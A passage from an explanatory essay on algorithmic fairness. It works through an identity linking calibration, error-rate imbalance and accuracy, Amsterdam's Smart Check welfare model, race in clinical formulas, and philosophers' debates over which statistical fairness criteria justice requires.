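| Average score of negatives | 0.38 − 0.243 = 0.137 | 0.6 × 0.4167 × 0.5833 = 0.1458 | 0.0200 |
| Share positive at each score | 0 | | 0 |

The products add up to 0.0375. The other side is the Brier score times the gap in group share, 0.18 × 0.2083, which is also 0.0375. Elzayn and Goldin call this number the "total unfairness budget".

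#### Where the identity comes from

The proof starts with the covariance between being positive and belonging to A, which measures how strongly the two go together. A quarter of the population is both positive and in A. If the two were unrelated, the share would be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the covariance is 0.05. It has three parts:

1. Some of it may remain among people with the same score. This is the weighted miscalibration, which is zero here.
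2. Some of the link between score and group remains among people with the same outcome. This is the weighted imbalance, 0.0375.
3. The rest, 0.0125, arises because positives score higher than negatives and A has a larger share of the positives.

The whole covariance equals the uncertainty, 0.24, times the gap in group share, 0.2083. The third part equals that product times 0.25, the difference between the average score of all positives (0.55) and that of all negatives (0.30). The other two parts, miscalibration and imbalance, must therefore add up to 0.24 × (1 − 0.25) × 0.2083. For a calibrated score, 0.24 × (1 − 0.25) is the Brier score, 0.18.

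The impossibility theorem follows from the identity because both kinds of unfairness can be zero only if the Brier score or the gap in group share is zero. When neither is zero, the identity gives the size of the conflict. The table applies it to four systems for the same 2,000 people. In the row for equal error rates, everyone the court flags gets a score of 0.61 and everyone else gets 0.28, which are the actual rates for flagged and unflagged people across both groups.

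| System | Brier score | Weighted imbalance | Weighted miscalibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for everyone | 0.240 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Equal error rates by lottery | 0.215 | 0 | 0.0448 | 0.0448 |
| 0.7 or 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.0375 | 0 | 0.0375 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.0188 | 0 | 0.0188 |

Moving from 0.4 for everyone to scores of 0.7 and 0.2 makes the system less fair if only imbalance counts. But the total falls, because the more accurate scores remove more miscalibration than the imbalance they add. The lottery removes the imbalance, but it creates a larger amount of miscalibration and makes the predictions worse.

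#### What the total can hide

The differences in the identity can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. In groups C and D, D's positives score 0.625 on average and C's score 0.4, while D's negatives score 0.25 and C's score 0.4. If the groups are the same size, the weighted differences are +0.0225 and −0.0225, which sum to zero. Yet people in C who won't re-offend score much higher on average than those in D who won't, and a threshold of 0.5 misses every positive in C.

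The total can also be small because a group is small, even if that group is severely disadvantaged. Each group's disparity is multiplied by its share of the people with a given outcome and by everyone else's share. The product of those shares is 0.25 for a group that makes up half of these people, but only about 0.01 for a group that makes up 1 percent. Elzayn and Goldin stress that the identity is a mathematical relationship and doesn't imply that one disparity makes up for another. A regulator worried about the largest gap can limit it directly.

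The identity takes this simple form only for yes-or-no outcomes. For numerical outcomes, better accuracy can increase the total, and the impossibility theorem may not apply. In one example, outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a system predicts 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. One group makes up 10 percent of the lower half and 90 percent of the upper half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The system is calibrated within groups and perfectly balanced, even though the groups have different average outcomes and the predictions are imprecise.

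#### When one group is harder to predict

Even with better predictions, equalizing error rates lowers overall accuracy if one group remains harder to predict. With scores of 0.7 and 0.2, the court misjudges 26 percent of A, the lowest rate these scores allow, and 22 percent of B. To equalize the rates, it has to make at least 40 more mistakes in B, which raises the overall rate from 24 to 26 percent. Than (2026) proves the general result in *No-Free-Fairness*: when two groups must have the same average loss, the overall average can't be lower than the best achievable for the harder group.

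Than also argues that limited data can cause disparities even when a perfect rule exists, because a small group provides few examples to learn from. That is a plausible reason to collect more data about small groups, but the formal bound is weak. It shows only that the expected ratio of the groups' costs is at least 1/4 in the worst case, and a ratio of 1, meaning perfect equality, would satisfy that bound.

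### Measured trade-offs

Elzayn and Goldin tested their identity on the COMPAS records and on three other standard datasets, which cover income, German credit and bank marketing. They trained four types of model with more and more features, and recalibrated each one. As the models became more accurate, total unfairness and the Brier score fell roughly together, though the mix of imbalance and miscalibration changed. Since the identity is a theorem, this mainly shows that it holds closely in samples of ordinary size.

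Their test of fairness methods is more informative, because the theorem doesn't determine how much accuracy a method will lose. They tried methods from two widely used software packages and a model they penalized for imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other and make predictions less accurate, so the total rose. On the COMPAS data, reducing the imbalance among positives reversed the imbalance among negatives.

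An influential earlier study by Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) found a much smaller loss of accuracy. It examined programs in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could help only a limited number of people. When the researchers adjusted the selection so that people in need had similar chances of receiving help whatever their group, the loss was negligible.

This is compatible with the larger losses in Broward County. If many people near the cutoff have similar risks, a program can replace some of them with members of another group and lose very little accuracy. The loss grows when the groups' risks are further apart, or when the institution must change decisions about people far from the cutoff. An institution therefore has to measure the loss on its own cases instead of relying on another program's results.

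### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a system meant to decide fairly which welfare applications to investigate, and it later gave journalists unusual access to the results. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials hoped the system would help the city investigate fewer people, find more errors, and save €2.4 million a year. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

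Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 66.7% | 60.4% |

The pattern resembles the one in the COMPAS dispute. Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts, but flags on non-Dutch applicants were slightly more likely to be correct.

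The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalize the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. This isn't the same as equalizing the false positive rate, which is the share flagged among only those who didn't warrant investigation. The figures above imply that about 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of Dutch applicants in the data warranted investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 14 percent of each whole group, the false positive rate would be about 35 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent for Dutch applicants.

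To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had warranted investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among those who had not, it did the opposite. In tests on earlier applications, this nearly equalized the share of wrongly flagged people by nationality. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in predictive value grew substantially, and that the model, which already wrongly flagged parents more often than people without children, now did so by a wider margin.

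#### What happened in the pilot

The city then tried the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. The model was now biased in the opposite direction, more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultant.

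The pilot doesn't show that fairness made the model less accurate, because too much else had changed. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A model trained on such cases will give ordinary applicants scores that are too high. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold could have prevented the excess flags, but it has no similar explanation for the reversed bias.

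Chance may have contributed to the reversal. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 160 of them. A 22 percent gap would mean it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Still, the pilot shows that a gap can reopen on new cases after a developer has closed it on old ones.

Pulitzer Center reports that caseworkers also reviewed the pilot applications, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced their process, so the city could no longer compare the two. The discrepancy matters because earlier tests had found caseworkers biased too, against women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam went back to the caseworkers' process when it dropped the model. A council of welfare recipients and advocates had opposed the project from early on, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate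 when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

### Race in clinical formulas

Smart Check was biased by nationality even though nationality wasn't one of its features. Hardt and colleagues explain that leaving out a group label often fails to prevent such bias because other features can reveal much the same information. Many medical formulas, by contrast, have used race openly, and KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from them.

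The best-known example is the formula that estimates how well a person's kidneys work. Until 2021, the usual version raised the result for Black patients by about 16 to 21 percent, according to *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026). Suppose patients can join a transplant list once their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would have received a result of about 21 or 22 and had to wait until the disease got worse. A new formula in 2021 left out race, but *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) notes that health systems have adopted it unevenly.

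American transplant centers also had to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. Epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) summarizes a study of more than 181,000 adults. Between January 2023 and June 2025, over 21,000 candidates received credit for a median of 1.7 more years of waiting. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. This is evidence that correcting the records helped patients, but it doesn't show whether the new formula estimates kidney function more accurately.

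Removing race can also make a formula less accurate and break its calibration within groups. Suppose that among patients of a certain age and weight, 12 percent of one group and 6 percent of another have diabetes, and the groups are equally large. A formula that uses group membership gives them scores of 0.12 and 0.06. Without it, everyone scores 0.09, which matches the overall average but is too low for the first group and too high for the second. If doctors offer a blood test to everyone who scores above 0.10, the patients with a 12 percent risk are no longer offered one. The Brier score worsens by only 0.0009, so a developer who watches overall accuracy might not notice the problem.

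Researchers cited in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argue that including race makes estimates of diabetes risk more precise and equitable. But when Corbett-Davies and colleagues added race to their model of violent re-offending in Broward County, its AUC didn't improve.

The effect on patients also depends on the direction of the adjustment. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* describes a calculator for the ten-year risk of heart disease that assigns Black patients a higher risk than otherwise similar patients, which may lead doctors to prescribe them more statins. Removing race from the kidney formula gives Black patients earlier access to treatment, but removing it from the heart calculator would lower their estimated risk, and fewer of them could be offered statins. Whether that is a correction or a harm depends on how often Black patients with a given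 score actually develop heart disease.

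## Which statistical criteria fairness requires

Checking how often Black patients with a given score develop heart disease tests calibration within groups. Testing for equal error rates involves taking the patients who later fell ill and comparing the share in each group who had received a low score. An imperfect calculator usually can't pass both tests when base rates differ. Either every such calculator is unfair, or fairness doesn't require both. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends the second answer in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), arguing that calibration within groups is the only proposed test that fairness could require.

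### The coin argument

Hedden imagines a population in which everyone receives a coin at random and then goes, again at random, to room A or room B. (The rooms have nothing to do with groups A and B in the worked population.) The coins are biased, and each has a label that gives its true chance of landing heads. A system predicts how each person's coin will land. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. The argument runs as follows:

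1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, every perfectly fair system satisfies it.
2. The coin reader is perfectly fair.
3. The coin reader can violate every proposed criterion except calibration within groups, even when base rates are equal.
4. So none of the other criteria is necessary for fairness.

Hedden uses "unfairness" to mean unfairness to individuals because of the group they belong to. The coin reader ignores rooms, the labels aren't a stand-in for rooms, and no other system could be expected to predict as well. Hedden calls the coin reader perfectly fair, not just fair on balance, to rule out the view that violating a statistical criterion always adds a little unfairness that other virtues can outweigh.

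For the third premise he puts 20 people in each room and supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Average score of heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
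| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Predictive value of "heads" | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Predictive value of "tails" | 7/8 | 3/5 |
| Share of wrong predictions | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Share predicted heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The last ten rows correspond to ten proposed criteria, and the rooms differ on all of them. Calibration is guaranteed because each score is the coin's true chance. In the impossibility theorem, the conflict comes from unequal base rates, but here the base rates are equal and the best possible predictor's results still differ between the rooms on every measure except calibration.

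### Why a fair system makes unequal errors

The rooms differ because the coins in room A are easier to predict. A prediction of heads for a coin labeled 0.75 is wrong a quarter of the time, and a prediction of tails for a coin labeled 0.125 is wrong an eighth of the time. Room A's expected number of mistakes is therefore 12 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.125 = 4. In room B every prediction is wrong 40 percent of the time, so the expected number of mistakes is 20 × 0.4 = 8.

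The difference in error rates between the rooms has little to do with how the system treats anyone. Suppose someone with a 0.75 coin in room A swaps places with someone who has a 0.6 coin in room B. Nobody's score or prediction changes, but the expected numbers of false positives and false negatives in each room do. The false positive rate becomes 3.15/10.15, or 31 percent, in room A and 3.85/9.85, or 39 percent, in room B, so the gap between those rates shrinks from ten percentage points to eight.

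This effect is called infra-marginality, and Ian Ayres first discussed it in 2002 in work on racial disparities in policing. A marginal case is a person close to the threshold. If a court applies one standard to everyone, the least risky person it flags will be equally risky in each group. An error rate doesn't measure that standard directly, because it averages over everyone, including people far from the threshold.

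Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can still be evidence of unfairness. For example, they may be a sign that a system relies on a proxy for race. The strength of this evidence depends on what an auditor knows about the clear and unclear cases in each group.

### Whether rooms can stand in for race

One objection to the second premise is that the coin reader can't be fair or unfair, because nobody acts on its predictions. Hedden replies that fairness would then be a property of decisions, so the criteria still wouldn't be requirements on predictions. He also points out that some philosophers think a belief alone can wrong a person. In 1995 a woman at a Washington club assumed that the Black historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner there, was staff, and handed him her coat check. Her assumption seems objectionable regardless of what she did about it. Finally, Hedden could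 attach prizes and penalties to the predictions, and the coin reader would still not treat anyone worse because of their room.

The case looks fair largely because people are assigned to rooms at random. Before the draw, each person is equally likely to be put in either room, so both rooms have the same expected error rates. The rates differ only once the assignment is known. Race is not randomly assigned in this way, and differences between racial groups can persist for generations. Hedden could drop the random assignment, since the system would process the labels in the same way if an official had deliberately sent the clear cases to room A. He would then have to persuade his critics that any unfairness lay with the official.

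Other philosophers object to the first premise, denying that a requirement of fairness must hold in every imaginable case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Their reasons depend on the group's history. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue similarly. On this view, a case about rooms can't show what fairness requires between racial groups.

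Hedden agrees that rooms have no history of oppression, but says he needs only one fair system that violates a criterion. One such system refutes the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but not the narrower claim that fairness requires them between groups with a history like that of Black and white Americans. Against the narrower claim, he can argue that the harm of an error depends on how the prediction is used. If a court used COMPAS to offer helpful services instead of to detain people, a higher false positive rate could benefit Black defendants. A defensible requirement would therefore have to specify how the predictions are used as well as the groups' history. The coin reader wouldn't be unfair under Lazar and Stone's condition anyway, because nobody can improve the predictions for room B.

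In *People Are Not Coins* (2022), Eleonora Viganò and colleagues object that the label describes a person's own coin, whereas lenders and courts predict what one person will do from data about other people. A second version of Hedden's case partly answers this. He takes any system whose scores match people's true chances of, say, defaulting on a loan, and again assigns the people to rooms at random. Injustice may have shaped who has which features, but the system isn't unfair to anyone because of their room.

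This version removes the coins but keeps the perfect scores and the random rooms. A real lender chooses which features to collect, and that choice affects whose cases look clear. The philosopher David Grant calls it "evidentiary unfairness" when a reliable borrower in a poor neighborhood has few records to distinguish her from neighbors who default. No better label exists in room B, but a lender might be able to find better evidence about this borrower. Unequal error rates can then be a sign that the lender has not looked hard enough.

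### Whether fairness requires calibration

The coin case does not rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but that alone is no reason to think fairness requires it. Hedden argues separately that if a given score meant a higher risk in one group than in another, anyone who wanted to know a person's risk would have to consider the person's group. The system would then in effect treat people differently because of their group.

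Requiring calibration within groups can conflict with another common idea of fairness, that a system should ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in room A have a 0.1 chance of heads and all those in room B have a 0.3 chance. Only a system that uses the room can be calibrated within both rooms. Hedden says that if he had to choose, he would keep calibration and let the system use group membership.

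#### One score and several groups

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, the philosopher Lily Hu attacks the claim that calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone. In her example, eight equally large sets of people all receive a score of 8, which should indicate a risk of 80 percent. The true rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
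| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, but not by sex. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. Her risk is 80 percent if an official classes her by race or age, 67.5 percent by sex, and 70 percent by all three. Because of the reference class problem, calibration by race doesn't determine which number applies to her.

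A defender might say that calibration only ensures that scores mean the same on average for, say, white and Black people. Lily Hu thinks this is little comfort to Emily, who received one score, not a separate one "as a white person". Hedden could instead say that miscalibration treats people unfairly because of their group. But a system that combines many features doesn't first class a person as white or female and then score her accordingly, and comparing rates can't show which group membership led to a wrong score. Finding the right reference class for each person wouldn't help either, because an official who could do that would know everyone's risk directly and wouldn't need calibration.

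Her objection does not affect the coin argument, which concerns the other criteria. Calibration also keeps some practical value. If a score is calibrated by race, a judge who knows only a defendant's score and race cannot estimate the risk any better than from the score alone. But calibration does not guarantee that two people with the same score have the same risk.

#### A hiring committee

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues from ordinary hiring that fairness doesn't require calibration. Past discrimination has kept women from gaining the experience a job needs, so 180 of 500 male applicants are qualified but only 20 of 500 female applicants are. A committee correctly judges 90 percent of qualified applicants and 90 percent of unqualified ones, whatever their sex:

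| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and approved | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified but approved | 32 | 48 |
| Share of approved applicants who are qualified | 84% | 27% |

Researchers often look for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. This committee would pass, since changing an applicant's sex would never change the verdict. Yet an approved man is about three times as likely to be qualified as an approved woman. Lippert-Rasmussen points out that three claims can't all be true:

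- In hiring, a lack of calibration isn't unfair bias.
- Hiring and criminal sentencing don't differ in this respect.
- In sentencing, a lack of calibration is unfair bias.

He keeps the claim about hiring because denying it has odd results. Suppose the committee gives every man five extra points. Approved men might still be more likely to be qualified than approved women, so men could call the procedure biased against them even though it favors them. He also finds no good reason to judge sentencing differently. If software reached the same verdict as the committee on every applicant, it would be strange to call one fair and the other biased. Whether the employer is private or public doesn't seem to matter either. He therefore rejects the claim about sentencing in cases where different base rates cause the lack of calibration.

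Hedden could reply that the committee violates equal predictive value, which he doesn't defend, and that it may have had calibrated probabilities in mind when it gave its verdicts. But if the committee produces only a yes or no, equal predictive value and calibration are nearly equivalent, and the example counts against his view. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that equal error rates may not be the right criterion either.

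### Rival accounts of fairness

#### Base rate tracking

Benjamin Eva defends base rate tracking, the requirement that gaps in average scores match gaps in base rates, on the ground that a difference in how a system treats two groups needs a matching difference between the groups themselves. He supports it with an insurer that scores drivers by their credit alone. The four sets of drivers are the same size:

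| | Risk score | Accident rate, young drivers | Accident rate, old drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good credit | 5% | 3.75% | 2.5% |
| Bad credit | 10% | 3.75% | 5% |
| Average | 7.5% | 3.75% | 3.75% |

Young and old drivers with the same score have different risks, so calibration within groups fails. Eva nonetheless thinks the system is fair to both groups, because old drivers fare worse than young ones at one score and better at the other, and the differences cancel. Lily Hu replies that this does not help an old driver with good credit. She also thinks the system may be unfair to young drivers, since it sorts them by a feature that does not predict their risk.

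Hedden's coin example can't refute base rate tracking, because the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. Any system that is calibrated within groups also satisfies the criterion. But the criterion is weak, because a court could shuffle the scores at random within each group of the worked population and still meet it. As a moral principle, it may also be too strict, because it requires the groups' average scores to differ whenever their base rates do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that airports screen everyone's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and many people think fairness requires this.

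In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva connects the criterion to a 2012 proposal by Cynthia Dwork and others that a system should treat similar individuals similarly. *Reevaluating COMPAS* applies the criterion to the court tool. Applying it to flags instead of scores can be misleading. In ProPublica's data, the racial gap in flags is twice the gap in base rates, but that doesn't show a fault in the scores, because the ratio is the same in the worked population, where every score is correct.

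#### Matched comparisons

In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) tries to keep both equal error rates and equal predictive value by applying them only to people who match in everything except the trait in question (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If an auditor matched people in the worked population by score, the two sets of 600 described earlier would remain, and these meet every criterion. In Hedden's rooms, no coin in one room matches a coin in the other, so comparing matched coins reveals no unfairness.

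The result of an audit depends on which traits the auditor matches. If Black loan applicants have lower incomes because of past discrimination, comparing only applicants with the same income leaves out the effect of that discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that an auditor can separate a trait like sex from everything associated with it. For example, a hiring system may favor people who studied mathematics. If society steers men toward mathematics and women away from it, studying mathematics may be part of being a man in that society, and comparing only men and women with the same mathematics background would remove part of the difference between the sexes.

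#### Equal concern

Two accounts treat a system's errors as evidence about the people who make or use it. Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. She argues that setting this ratio involves judging how bad it is to jail a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one, and that fairness requires the same judgment for Black and white defendants. Babic and Johnson King say that a decision-maker must care equally about each group, and they treat a difference in this ratio between groups as initial evidence that he doesn't.

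In the worked population, the court makes 180 false positives and 80 false negatives in group A, and 60 false positives and 160 false negatives in group B. Yet it applies the same threshold to everyone, so it weighs the two errors the same way in both groups. Hellman recognizes that base rates affect the ratio of these errors and therefore treats a difference only as a sign of unfairness. The coin example is a reason for even more caution, because the ratios differ even though the base rates are equal and there is a single threshold. Room A has three false positives for each false negative, and room B has one. An auditor who suspects unequal concern would learn more by comparing the risk of the people just above the threshold in each group.

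#### Equal prospects for the equally deserving

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, argue that the right criterion depends on what a decision is for. Their principle has three parts:

- J is whatever justifies giving people different outcomes, such as need.
- U is the benefit or harm that a person receives.
- G is a group that matters widely in social life, such as a race or sex, but doesn't itself justify a difference.

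Fairness then requires, for any two groups g and g′ and every level j of what justifies a difference,

E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j).

Loi and colleagues propose, as one necessary condition of fairness, that equally deserving people have the same average prospects whatever their group. They leave the question of who deserves what to other theories.

Suppose a city gives cash to keep children in school, and a just result would be for the money to reach exactly those who would otherwise drop out. Then J, which justifies a difference in treatment, is whether a child would drop out, and U, the benefit or harm, is the cash. The principle requires equal error rates, meaning that children who would drop out have the same chance of cash in each racial group, and likewise for children who wouldn't. Now suppose a company decides which amateurs may drive a Formula 1 car. U is what happens on the track,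 and J is the company's recommendation. The principle then requires equal predictive value, meaning that people who receive the same recommendation face the same risk whatever their group.

Loi and colleagues acknowledge that the principle has a drawback in the school case. If the city equalized error rates by lottery, as in the example population, some children in group B would receive money even though they had a lower risk than children in group A who received none.

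The principle also shows why people disagree about bail. If only a future crime could justify detention, then all defendants who wouldn't commit one are equally deserving, and the principle requires equal false positive rates. But if the risk known to the court can justify detention, then defendants with the same risk are equally deserving, and a single threshold satisfies the principle. Statistics can't settle which view is right. The coins aren't a counterexample to the principle, because rooms aren't socially important groups.

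### What a wrongly flagged defendant can complain about

Suppose a court detained a Black defendant because of his COMPAS score, and he would not have been arrested again. The philosopher Robert Long calls it a fallacy to conclude, from the higher false positive rate for Black defendants, that this defendant's race exposed him to a greater risk of the mistake. A white defendant with the same answers would have received the same score, so the higher rate gives the Black defendant no reason to wish he were white.

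Lippert-Rasmussen applies the same reasoning to calibration. In the hiring case, a larger share of approved women than of approved men are unqualified. An unqualified man might complain about this, but he would gain nothing by being a woman, because an unqualified woman has the same 10 percent chance of approval. If Long's argument defeats the demand for equal error rates, a similar one defeats the demand for calibration, at least where base rates differ.

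Both arguments assume that a result is unfair because of race only if changing the person's race, and nothing else, would change the result. Loi and colleagues reject this assumption. They would call it at least somewhat unfair if courts convicted 30 percent of innocent Black men and 20 percent of innocent white men, even if race didn't cause the gap. A stable link between race and conviction would be enough. Those who think that race partly consists of the social conditions people live in have a different reason to reject the assumption, since they think nobody can change a person's race and keep everything else the same.

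All sides can accept the principle of treating like cases alike. Hedden and Long would compare the defendant with white defendants whose features indicate the same risk, and find that the tool treated him the same. Defenders of equal error rates would compare him with white defendants who also would not have been arrested again, and find that the tool treated people like him worse. Babic and Johnson King would ask whether the county cared as much about his freedom as about a white defendant's. Further analysis of the same records won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what fairness is.

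### Critics of statistical criteria

Some critics doubt that any such comparison can settle whether a system is fair. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, imagines a court with a perfect risk tool. The tool would be calibrated and make no errors, but would still flag more people in the group with the higher base rate. Green argues that the higher risk among Black Americans results from past and present discrimination. Detaining more of them because of that risk would punish them further for having been discriminated against, and the tool's perfect accuracy would make this look fair.

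He calls an approach limited to the moment of decision "formal" algorithmic fairness. In his alternative, "substantive" algorithmic fairness, reformers first ask whether a gap in risk reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If so, he suggests two kinds of reform. Governments can reduce the gap, for instance by improving access to education, welfare and housing. They can also make a high risk score less harmful by detaining fewer people and offering support instead. Algorithms may help with either, for example by finding people whose criminal records the state can clear.

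These reforms would reduce the harm from conflicts between criteria, but a judge who must decide a case today would still face the conflict. Green's practical advice is also close to Hedden's. Hedden compares a fair algorithm to a charge for driving in a city at rush hour. If the charge hurts poor drivers, the government can keep it and cut their income tax. Likewise, it can keep an accurate predictor and address inequality elsewhere. Where such measures are politically impossible, he accepts that an agency may have good reason to change or abandon an algorithm that is fair in itself. The two differ mainly on whether an algorithm can be fair in itself.

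Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks it is misguided to ask which statistical criteria fairness requires. In his view, harm and justice depend on the whole institution that makes a decision, so we can learn little about either from its algorithm's statistics. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, people could still ask whether a state should jail anyone for a crime they haven't committed, and defendants would still need a way to challenge their scores.

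Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed audits for bias, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested one tool that rates applicants from videos, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. A tool that rated applicants at random would flag equal shares of men and women and have equal error rates for both, so it could pass many bias audits, but it would waste applicants' time on a meaningless test. Loi and colleagues similarly accept that a lottery satisfies their own principle but often gives people what they don't deserve.

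These examples show that a system can pass the tests and still be unjust, but not that the tests are useless. Narayanan regards unequal error rates as a meaningful warning that an institution may be discriminating, but he objects to treating equality on such a measure as a target that a developer must meet. In 2016, for instance, Amazon chose the neighborhoods for its free same-day delivery by cost and efficiency, and the share of Black residents it covered was less than half the share of white residents. He thinks no formula can determine how far a company must make up for centuries of inequality, and that the public should decide this through democratic politics. But people could debate Amazon's choice only because someone had compared the coverage by race.

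## Turning a probability into a decision

A court that has settled its dispute about fairness and bought a calibrated tool must still decide what a score of 0.7 justifies. Someone has to judge how bad each kind of mistake is before the court can apply the threshold rule. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether the people who estimate the probability must also make that judgment.

### The argument from inductive risk

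The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists must make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Since no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want to be far surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. If wrongly accepting the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold for accepting it is a probability of 99.9 percent. A ratio of 9 to 1 for the buckles gives a threshold of 90 percent. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, after Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

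Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion, that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let each user decide whether to act on it. Suppose the evidence makes it 99 percent likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey, but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. If a scientist simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake.

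Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 99 percent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 99 percent, which also requires a standard of evidence. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. But he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that his view doesn't look much like real science, in which physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

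Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, made the objection more concrete by looking at choices scientists make before they have a probability to report. In one of her examples, a 1978 study, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumors. Pathologists have since re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers twice and counted different numbers of tumors. The last group, seven experts working at the paper industry's request in 1990, could not agree and took a majority vote.

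A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer and puts the public at risk if she is wrong, while calling them all cancers may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this, because they could have recognized the higher doses from the visible liver damage. The 1990 count led Maine to relax its rules.

A regulator who receives only the final estimate can't apply her own values to the borderline slides, because she doesn't know which ones they were. Jeffrey could ask the pathologists for a probability for each slide. That would help, but they would still have to decide which slides to discard and which statistical model to trust. For Douglas, the consequences of an error should affect how much evidence scientists demand, but scientists should not count their values as evidence about whether dioxin causes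 cancer.

Some risk analysts hope to keep estimating probabilities separate from making decisions by leaving all value judgments to an explicit decision analysis at the end. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that some versions of the argument from inductive risk fail, but hold that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

### Values inside a risk score

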